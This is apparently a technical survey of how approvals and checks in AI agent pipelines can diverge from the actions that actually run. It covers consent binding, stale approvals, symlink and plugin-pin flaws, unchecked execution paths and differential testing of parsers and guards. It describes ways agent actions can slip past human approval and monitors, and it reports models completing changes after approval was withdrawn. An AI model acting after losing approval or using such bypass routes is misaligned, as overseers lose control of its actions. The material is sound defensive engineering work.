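*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines *Consent Integrity* as four conditions for a trustworthy approval. A trusted program must compute the approval display from the action itself, not from the agent's description. The display must include the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations and irreversible deletion. The agent must be unable to alter the display or answer the approval request. No other action may run under the approval.

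Weng's prototype handles the last condition by hashing the exact action. In a small test, it refused all three substitutions, as expected from its design. The second condition was much harder to meet because the prototype has to explain shell commands. If it can't analyse a command, it marks the command as "uninspectable" and asks the user.

Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% and let the other 10.0% through without a prompt because they used programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as uninspectable, mostly because their programs were not on that list. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more misuse through. A typed tool such as `write_file` largely avoids this problem because its effect is known in advance.

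Weng's prototype assumes a sandbox that sends every action through the trusted program and a display that the agent can't reach, but it implements neither. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built such a display in *Approve What, Exactly?*, drawing on a European rule for online payments. The rule makes a payer's confirmation code valid only for the amount and recipient that the payer saw.

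ASU is a gateway on a separate machine that converts each tool call into a canonical record and stores the record. If the call needs approval, the user opens a page on their phone that the gateway has rendered from the record. The phone signs the record's hash with a passkey, a cryptographic key whose public half the gateway holds. The gateway then runs the stored record and refuses a resubmitted call if the hash differs.

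The page lists every recipient in its title, shows invisible characters as codes, and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box labelled untrusted. The signature also gives an investigator evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own logs. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a common format for such evidence.

Kodathala and colleagues tested binding and display separately. In scripted trials with a simulated approver, they changed the arguments after approval, reused an old approval, extended one to a new recipient, or retargeted a link. Every attempt succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against ASU.

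The display made the largest difference when the agent misdescribed its action. In 609 cases based on AgentDojo, a simulated approver who compared the screen with the task approved 54% of harmful actions when the screen showed only the agent's description, and 3% when it showed ASU's page. An approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible still approved 54% with ASU's page, but 5% when the explanation was removed.

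Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the page. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test pages contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. The phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the agent's computer, but no test compromised that computer's display, which is when a separate device should help.

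None of those approvers was a person, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested people and found that they approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with the most informative design. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts as that design led to 39 unsafe approvals, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Builders should therefore show approvers the facts before spending much effort on how to arrange them.

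To reduce the number of prompts, ASU also lets a user tick "allow similar". The approval then covers later actions that differ only in text, up to a length limit, and in an amount, up to a cap. Recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same. In the simulations, this option reduced the rate of wrongly approved messages to new recipients from 20% to zero for an approver who usually read the page. For one who approved 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

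### Checking that the approval still holds

A hash shows that the action is the same, but the reasons for approving it may have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for repaired flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample shows what can go wrong but not how often.

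Santos-Grueiro's proposal, *commit-time authorisation*, requires the service that makes a change to confirm, in the same atomic step, that a valid approval covers it. The approval must be live and match the exact effect. The facts it depended on must still be true, any required earlier steps must be complete, and the branch of work containing the action must not have been cancelled.

All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose one manager approves a change to version 7 of the returns file. A colleague's edit then creates version 8, and a second manager approves a change to version 8 but withdraws the approval. A badly written program could check separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version. The first manager's approval would satisfy one check and the second manager's would satisfy the other, so the program would allow the write although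 no live approval covers version 8.

A program should test whether one approval satisfies every condition, written ∃J ∀c, where J is an approval and c is a condition. It makes a mistake if it instead tests ∀c ∃J, meaning that each condition is satisfied by some approval, possibly a different one for each. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to show that the first test avoids this mistake, provided that the services report honestly and give each approval its own identifier. The mistake appeared only in cases built for the study, but it is easy to make when a program gets the facts it checks from different services.

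Agents may not make these checks reliably themselves. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions held, then withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through. The table gives the number of unauthorised completions in 36 runs for two of the models.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal about the change | 25 | 30 |
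| A tool for checking status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice in an earlier result | 1 | 0 |

A notice helps a good deal, and a status tool helps if the model uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. But an approval can disappear after the agent's last check, so the service still has to check the approval itself.

In a set of programming tasks, GPT, Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 tried to publish a bug fix to the live system after the owner had withdrawn approval without telling them. A service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agent then published to a test system, which its instructions permitted.

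Task scores can hide the problem. The official scorer of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave full credit to all 13 changes that agents made after losing approval, because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

The extra check adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker took, on average, less than a millisecond longer than a simpler one, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Refused work is a bigger drawback. When 16 programs tried to change one record at once, each with an approval for the same version, only the first succeeded. An approval that covers an entire record also fails when someone changes an unrelated field. Limiting the conditions to facts that the action depends on allowed all nine harmless cases that broader conditions had blocked.

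If different services manage approvals and the file, one can't lock the other's data. The approval service can instead issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. If a manager then withdraws the approval, the change may still go through, so the reservation should last only as long as the write needs.

### Where the designs differ

| Design | What must match when the action runs | What it assumes |
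|---|---|---|
| Weng | The exact action | Every action passes through the trusted program, and the agent can't reach the display |
| Kodathala and colleagues | The stored call, with an unused and unexpired approval | The gateway, phone and approval page are honest, and the approver reads the page |
| Santos-Grueiro | The exact effect and the facts behind its approval | Services report facts honestly, and the policy names every relevant fact |

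In the returns example, ASU would show the manager the right file and write the approved text, but it would also overwrite a colleague's new line unless the tool's arguments included the file's expected contents. Santos-Grueiro's design would stop the write if the policy listed the file's version as a condition, but it doesn't determine what the manager sees. The two designs are compatible, and a builder would do well to combine them.

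None of these designs works if the agent has another route to the resource. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a code change and waits for approval to merge it. If the agent also holds the credential for merging, it can skip the approval. Only the component that checks approvals should have that credential.

Many agent frameworks leave it to developers to tie an approval to the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues could test this link in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the action (those in OpenAI's Agents SDK, the MCP Python SDK and AutoGen's code-approval function), one did so partly, and four did not. In those four, other code could change the arguments between approval and execution, and researchers have reproduced such failures in released products. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state could make an approved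 action run twice. Developers can prevent several of these failures by storing each approval with a one-time number and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run.

LangChain's approval component, in the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, doesn't recheck external state before it runs an approved tool. It can therefore act on an outdated approval even when nobody else is changing the record. All five models requested two changes to a ticket in one message, and both changes received approval for version 7. The first change created version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain still ran the second change.

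### GhostApproval

In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a defect in how some coding assistants handle symbolic links. The assistants showed the link's path in the approval window but wrote to the link's target. A user could therefore approve what looked like an edit to a project file and change a file elsewhere on the computer. *Consent Integrity and the Lies-in-the-Loop Attack* (2026) reports that the defect affected six products, but it is a personal blog post and so a weak source for the number.

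The fix is to resolve the path before showing the approval window, display the target there, and check the target again when opening the file. OpenClaw has fixed a related defect from Santos-Grueiro's collection, in which someone approved a working directory and a link in its path later pointed to a different location.

Anthropic's position was that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. This has some merit, since a coding assistant can't vouch for everything in a project that its user has declared trustworthy, but a link can lead out of the trusted folder. Approving the edit isn't decisive either, because the user approved the path shown in the window and couldn't tell from it where the link led. According to Santos-Grueiro, Claude Code's documentation does describe a second check of where a path leads when the program opens a file.

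Folder trust also protects the user only if nothing in the folder runs before the user grants it. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that broke this condition. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog. A separate flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust.

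A gateway on another machine can't follow links on the agent's computer, so ASU resolves links only if the program that performs the write runs on the gateway's machine. Otherwise, the tool server has to resolve the path and report the target before anyone approves the action.

### Plugin4Shell

Version names can mislead in the same way. Coding agents often install plugins from Git, which stores successive versions of a project. A *commit ID* is a hash that identifies one version, while a branch is a name that points to a newer version each time developers add commits to it. Pinning a plugin to a commit ID should therefore mean that the user always gets the version they approved.

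In Plugin4Shell, disclosed in September 2026, four agents asked Git for the pinned version but did not verify that the checkout had put that version's files in place. Santos-Grueiro lists a Claude Code advisory that fits this description. The user approved a plugin at a pinned commit, but Claude Code ran the newest commit on a branch of the same name. The advisory names a Claude Code release that fixes the flaw.

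After the checkout, the harness can prevent this by getting the full ID of the checked-out commit from Git, comparing it with the pin, and refusing to load the plugin if they differ. This is step 5 of the procedure applied to a plugin. The check doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads later, which needs its own pins.

### Names inside the tool

Some names in a tool call are resolved only when the tool runs. In "Email the price list to `suppliers`", the `suppliers` list may contain 40 addresses when the manager approves the call and 41 when it runs an hour later, although the call hasn't changed. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, calls this *stale consent*. Its program, EffectGuard, does a trial run so that the person can approve the result instead of the call. Here, the manager would see the 40 addresses.

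*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties the approval to the starting state. For a request to cancel the unshipped items in an order, for example, business rules determine in advance which items qualify and how much to refund. The approval lists those changes and the data that must stay the same, and permits one execution. This takes more work than approving a call, because someone has to write the rules for each kind of task.

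*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command before deciding whether to approve it, so the effect doesn't have to be predicted. A language model then reviews the command with a report of what it did. If the model approves, the system keeps the state that the command has already produced, so there is no second run that could turn out differently. This works only for changes that the system can discard, such as edits in an isolated copy of a project, and not for actions such as emailing a supplier.

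### Changes between check and use

An agent can also act on stale information when no approval is required. For example, it might find a free slot in a calendar and book a meeting a few seconds later, after someone else has taken the slot. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this problem, which is known as time of check to time of use (TOCTOU).

The researchers started with AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and kept 66, leaving out injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They then examined each task by hand and flagged 56 in which one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. The flag means that a change between the two calls could cause harm, not that one occurred.

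Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, by now an old model:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to encourage the agent to check and act in one step. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State monitoring watches for pairs of tools that a model has marked as risky together. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
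- Tool fusing joins two calls into one, so that the model doesn't have to think between them. In the Slack tasks, it reduced the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the three lowered the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. If each task ran once, the drop in vulnerable trajectories amounts to about three tasks. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of trajectories had a vulnerability when 55 of the 66 plans did.

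The shorter gap is the more convincing result, and joining a read to the write that depends on it is good practice. But things can still change during a short gap. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, rechecking the approval just before the write caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the recheck and the write. Tool fusing also can't shorten the wait for a manager, who may take an hour to answer. The comparison in step 5 works however long the wait was.

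Agents that use websites have less control over the final step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a page can change after an agent looks at it. The layout may shift so a click lands on a different button, or a button may stay in place while the price beside it rises. This happens on ordinary websites, which load parts of a page late and include material from other companies. According to Rashidi, the problem affected ten open-source browser agents.

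Suppose the shop's agent may spend up to 50,000 yen on mugs, and a supplier's page shows a total of 48,000. If the total rises to 52,000 before the agent clicks "Order", the order exceeds the limit. On a website that the shop runs, the server can check the page version, the button and the amount in the same step as the order, as Santos-Grueiro's browser test did. On the supplier's site, the agent can only read the total again just before clicking, which leaves a shorter gap in which the total can change. If the supplier accepts orders through an interface with a maximum price, the agent should use that interface, because the supplier's system can then refuse an order above the limit.

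## Testing a pipeline for divergence

An auditor first finds the places in a pipeline where a check and an executor can receive different content, then runs tests there. The search comes first because a test can only compare components that the auditor knows about.

### Listing the components

The auditor can start with one real request and save what passes at every hop. For the shop's refund, the list might look like this:

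| Component | Receives | Passes on | Check at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's interface | Tokens | JSON text | None |
| Gateway | JSON text | Rewritten JSON text | List of allowed tools |
| Harness | JSON text | Parsed object | Refund limit |
| Approval window | Parsed object | One sentence | Manager |
| Refund server | JSON text | Payment request | Schema validation |
| Bank | Payment request | Payment | Cap on each payment |

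For each check, the auditor lists every step between the representation the check reads and the action. After the manager reads the sentence, the harness writes the object as text, the server parses that text and fills in its defaults, and the bank reads the server's request. No steps come between the bank's cap and the payment. The checks with the most steps after them need the most testing.

The list should also give each component's version and settings, the defaults it adds, and the fields it drops. A component with two modes needs an entry for each. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that one parser in vLLM, a program that runs language models, could return different arguments for the same text depending on whether it arrived whole or in pieces.

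A single trace misses components that run only occasionally, such as a backup model from another provider, the code that retries a malformed call, or the code that resumes a paused session. The auditor has to look for these in the source code and configuration files.

### Finding actions that no check reads

Some actions take effect without passing any check, so the check has no reading of them at all. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, present a way to measure how often this happens. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool server over the web, starting another program, or leaving a job with a scheduler. They also describe eight arrangements of controls and work out which paths each one covers:

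| Where the control sits | Paths checked | Blocked | Depends on the setup | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway in front of web tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission rules plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
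| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Blocked" means something outside the policy, such as a firewall, stops the action. The kernel's count is high because it is the core of the operating system and handles every file and network operation.

Five paths escape every arrangement except the kernel's:

- file and network operations that the harness process performs directly
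- traffic through a local helper program
- jobs left with a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Some entries in the table are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of direct operations, but coding assistants often ask before editing a file, as the GhostApproval case showed. They also count two paths as unchecked under permission rules plus a gateway, although a gateway alone may check them. An auditor should therefore use the table to decide what to test, but not assume that it describes a particular product.

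A gateway receives the tool's name and all its arguments. A kernel control receives the file or network address that a process used, but not the tool call or session that led to it, so it could stop writes outside the exports folder but couldn't enforce a refund limit.

The guardscope program first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then tests the deployed control:

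1. It starts the harness, the control and a separate kernel sensor, all at fixed versions.
2. It sends an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that had failed to start would look like one that misses everything.
3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every run is the same.
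4. It compares the control's log with the sensor's record and labels each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. A denial counts only if the sensor found no trace of the action.

Toyoda and colleagues ran this test on all eight arrangements. Permission rules plus Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. ActPlane, a kernel control, missed all seven tool calls but checked every other action except one network message of a type it doesn't monitor. Adding ActPlane to the rules and gateway would apparently leave only that message unchecked, though the study didn't test them together.

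ActPlane's result also shows that the 13 paths in the kernel row are an upper limit, because a control covers only the operations it monitors. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table depends on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action passed a point where the control could make a decision, which may still have been wrong.

For the shop, an auditor would add test actions for every path the agent can use, then compare the operating system's record with the checks' logs. Each action missing from those logs needs a check, a block, or a written decision to accept the risk. A block is often the easiest to add. For example, if the agent needs the network only to reach the gateway, a firewall can block all its other connections.

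### How differential testing developed

Where a check exists, the auditor has to find out whether it parses input the same way as the executor. *Differential testing* runs the same input through two or more programs that should handle it alike and looks for differences. The auditor doesn't have to work out the correct result for each input, which would often mean writing another parser.

*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to eight libraries that check website certificates. Random bytes almost never form a certificate, and people can't write enough test certificates by hand. The researchers therefore cut 243,246 real certificates into parts and recombined them, with some changes, into 8,127,600 new ones. All of them were formatted as certificates, but many broke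 the rules for a valid one.

The libraries differed in 208 distinct ways, which came from only 15 causes. An auditor should therefore group the differences by cause before counting them as faults. Some may be harmless, because a standard can leave a choice to the implementer.

Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons for rejection. When an expired certificate also came from an untrusted issuer, some browsers reported only the expiry, a warning that many users ignore. The model in an agent pipeline uses error messages to correct its calls, so the auditor should compare the messages too.

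*T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) applied differential testing to web servers and to proxies, which pass requests on to other servers. The tool varied web requests according to a grammar and looked only for differences in how programs read the body of a request. It had no information about which parts of a program's code an input had reached.

Its successor, *Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024), removed both limits. It placed a logging server behind each of six proxies and compared whole requests before and after the proxy. The tool reused inputs that reached new code only if the proxy had accepted them. Without that condition, it spent more and more of its time on error handling.

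The tool discarded changes that every proxy made and grouped the rest by which proxies made them. The researchers examined the smallest groups first. This approach suits an agent's gateway, which also rewrites what it forwards. Tool results can also change on their way back to the model, so it makes sense to test both directions. Mu, Chen and colleagues tested both directions of web traffic in *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, using a tool they evaluated on 19 web programs.

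### A test harness for tool calls

The study by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz provides a current design for tool calls. It has three parts.

The *generator* produces JSON arguments from a grammar and a set of changes. It uses a fixed random seed so that another team can reproduce the inputs. It also produces ordinary calls as controls, on which all components should agree.

A *wrapper* around each component passes the raw bytes to the component's production code. For one MCP SDK, the wrapper starts the SDK's own server and sends it the call, because testing only the SDK's JSON library could miss a later conversion. The wrapper returns either a rejection or the resulting call, with the fields sorted and each value labelled with its type.

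For each pair of results, the *comparator* records whether the parsers agreed, they disagreed, or only one accepted the input. It does no parsing, so it can't introduce its own parser differential.

For the shop's refund tool, three test calls might give these results:

| Arguments | Check's reading | Server's reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"amount": 9000, "currency": "JPY"}` | 9,000 yen | 9,000 yen | Agree |
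| `{"amount": 9000}` | 9,000 yen | 9,000 dollars | Disagree |
| `{"amount": "9000", "currency": "JPY"}` | 9,000 yen | Rejected | Accepted by only one |

The last call doesn't cause a wrong payment, because the server rejects it. If the server accepted a call that the check couldn't parse, the outcome would depend on the harness. Some programs treat a failed parse as "nothing to check" and continue, so the auditor should confirm that this harness blocks any call the check can't parse.

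To find the disagreements that make the check unsound, the auditor can apply the policy to both readings and look for calls that the policy allows under the check's reading but not under the executor's. The other disagreements are worth recording in case the policy changes.

The comparator detects differences only in what it compares. For inputs with repeated or near-identical names, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared only the value of the affected field. That was enough for their question, but an auditor should compare the whole call and then ignore differences known to be harmless.

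The tests need crafted inputs, because no disagreement showed up with the ordinary controls in the study ("Parsing structured tool calls once"). For shell commands, the wrapper can end in a reporting program like the one Yang and colleagues used ("Following a shell command from the model to the shell").

### Round trips

A *round-trip test* can find some mistakes that differential testing misses because all the programs share them. A program parses an input, writes the result out and parses that output. The two parsed results should be equal. The test also works across a hop, where one component writes the output and the next one parses it.

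A round-trip test can miss damage done by the first parse. For example, a parser that uses floating point rounds the order number 9007199254740993 down by one. Writing and reparsing the rounded number does not change it again, so the test passes.

The auditor should start with known values. The test writes each value, such as an order number, into a call, sends the call through the pipeline to a test server, and compares what arrives with the original. Useful values include long order numbers, numbers with leading zeros, amounts with decimals, names with accents, and empty fields.

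### The same action in different words

When a model checks actions, the auditor also needs an *invariance test*, which presents the same action in different forms and compares the verdicts. TOOLROSETTA is an example (see "Judging an action by a model or from a summary"). The auditor should also resubmit the original wording as a control, like the placebos in that study.

Suppose a guard blocks 200 harmful actions. When the auditor resubmits them unchanged, the guard allows 4, or 2%. When the auditor rewords them, the guard allows 14, or 7%. The rewording therefore accounts for about five percentage points. The auditor should count harmful actions that the guard newly allows separately from harmless ones that it newly blocks.

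A guard that approves everything would pass this test, so the auditor also needs pairs with similar wording but different actions, such as moving a folder to the trash and deleting it permanently. If the policy allows only one of them, the guard's verdicts have to differ.

### Comparing logs in production

Test inputs may not resemble the calls that customers trigger, so the comparison should continue after launch. The check logs the call it approved, the executor logs the call it ran, and a program matches the two by call ID.

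Both logs have to cover the complete call, including defaults, or they can match when the calls differ, as in the refund example. Each side can write its reading in canonical form and log the hash. Comparing the hashes shows whether the calls differ but not how, so the shop also needs to keep the full calls somewhere with restricted access.

The program should also report any action without an approval, because that action may have taken a path that no check covers. An action missing from both logs won't appear in this comparison, so the audit needs a separate record, such as the bank's list of payments. To test the alarm, the auditor can insert a harmless mismatch and see whether anyone receives a warning.

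### What a clean test shows

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 300 clean trials would happen only 4.9% of the time.

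The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If the shop makes 2,000 refunds a month, 300 clean trials are compatible with about 20 misread refunds a month. A bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials. If the logs show no mismatch in a month of 2,000 real refunds, the bound for refunds like those is 0.15%.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. After a repair, the auditor should start a new count with new inputs, because the repair may work only for the old ones.

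The trials also have to be independent. Giving a parser the same bytes 300 times amounts to one trial, because the parser will do the same thing each time. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore counted each distinct input once. Even distinct inputs may not be independent. If 300 calls come from ten templates and all the calls from one template succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

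The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the generator always includes a currency, even a million trials without a divergence provide no evidence about calls that omit it.

A low failure rate on randomly sampled inputs is also weak evidence of safety against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Brubaker and colleagues found that GnuTLS, one of eight TLS libraries they tested, accepted some certificates it should have rejected. None of their 243,246 real certificates triggered this fault. If those certificates had been independent trials, they would have put the failure rate below about one in 81,000. But anyone who knew of the fault could make a certificate that triggered it every time.

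If the pipeline faces an adversary, the better evidence is a design in which the executor cannot read an input differently from the validator, such as the shared parse. The auditor should also have people who know the design try to defeat it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested each defence with the inputs that worked best against it and found weaknesses that a random sample could easily have missed.

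### Acceptance criteria

The auditor should set the number of trials and the acceptable failure rates before testing, so that the results don't influence them.

| Criterion | Evidence that meets it |
|---|---|
| Every action passes a check, or something blocks it | Test actions on every available path, with no unexplained entry in the operating system's record |
| The check and the executor use the same call | Code that gives both the same object or a sealed canonical copy. Failing that, a differential test that finds no allowed call with a forbidden reading |
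| The harness refuses calls that the check can't parse | No such call in the test led to an action |
| Every hop preserves values | Known order numbers, amounts and names arrive unchanged |
| A guard judges the action, not its wording | Rewording makes the guard miss few additional harmful actions, and it can still tell similar-looking actions apart |
| An approval covers one exact action | The executor refuses every call that changed, or lost its approval, while waiting |
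| Logs expose mismatches | A month of matching records, and an alarm when the auditor inserts a mismatch |

A low failure rate satisfies the second criterion only if nobody outside the company can influence the input. If a customer or a web page can influence it, even one allowed call with a forbidden reading should fail the audit, however rarely it appeared in the tests.

These results apply to the versions that the auditor tested. Both guardscope and the tool-call study record the exact version of every component, and a builder should do the same. Several kinds of change call for new tests:

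- **A new library version:** repeat the full differential and round-trip tests, not just the case that the update was meant to fix, because a fix can introduce a new disagreement, as in the MCP SDK for Go.
- **A new model:** repeat the invariance test if the model is a guard. If it is the agent's model, collect new calls and see which optional fields it leaves out.
- **A new gateway:** list the components and paths again, then repeat the tests for every hop after the gateway.
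- **A changed schema:** test missing and undeclared fields again. The harness can catch unannounced changes by comparing the schema's hash with the approved one, and should stop if they differ.
- **An operating-system update:** check that every control still starts. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. Sending an action that the policy must deny at each start would reveal such a failure.

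A provider can also change a hosted model or its interface without the builder doing anything. Builders can run a small, fixed set of test calls every day to find out when they need to repeat the full tests.
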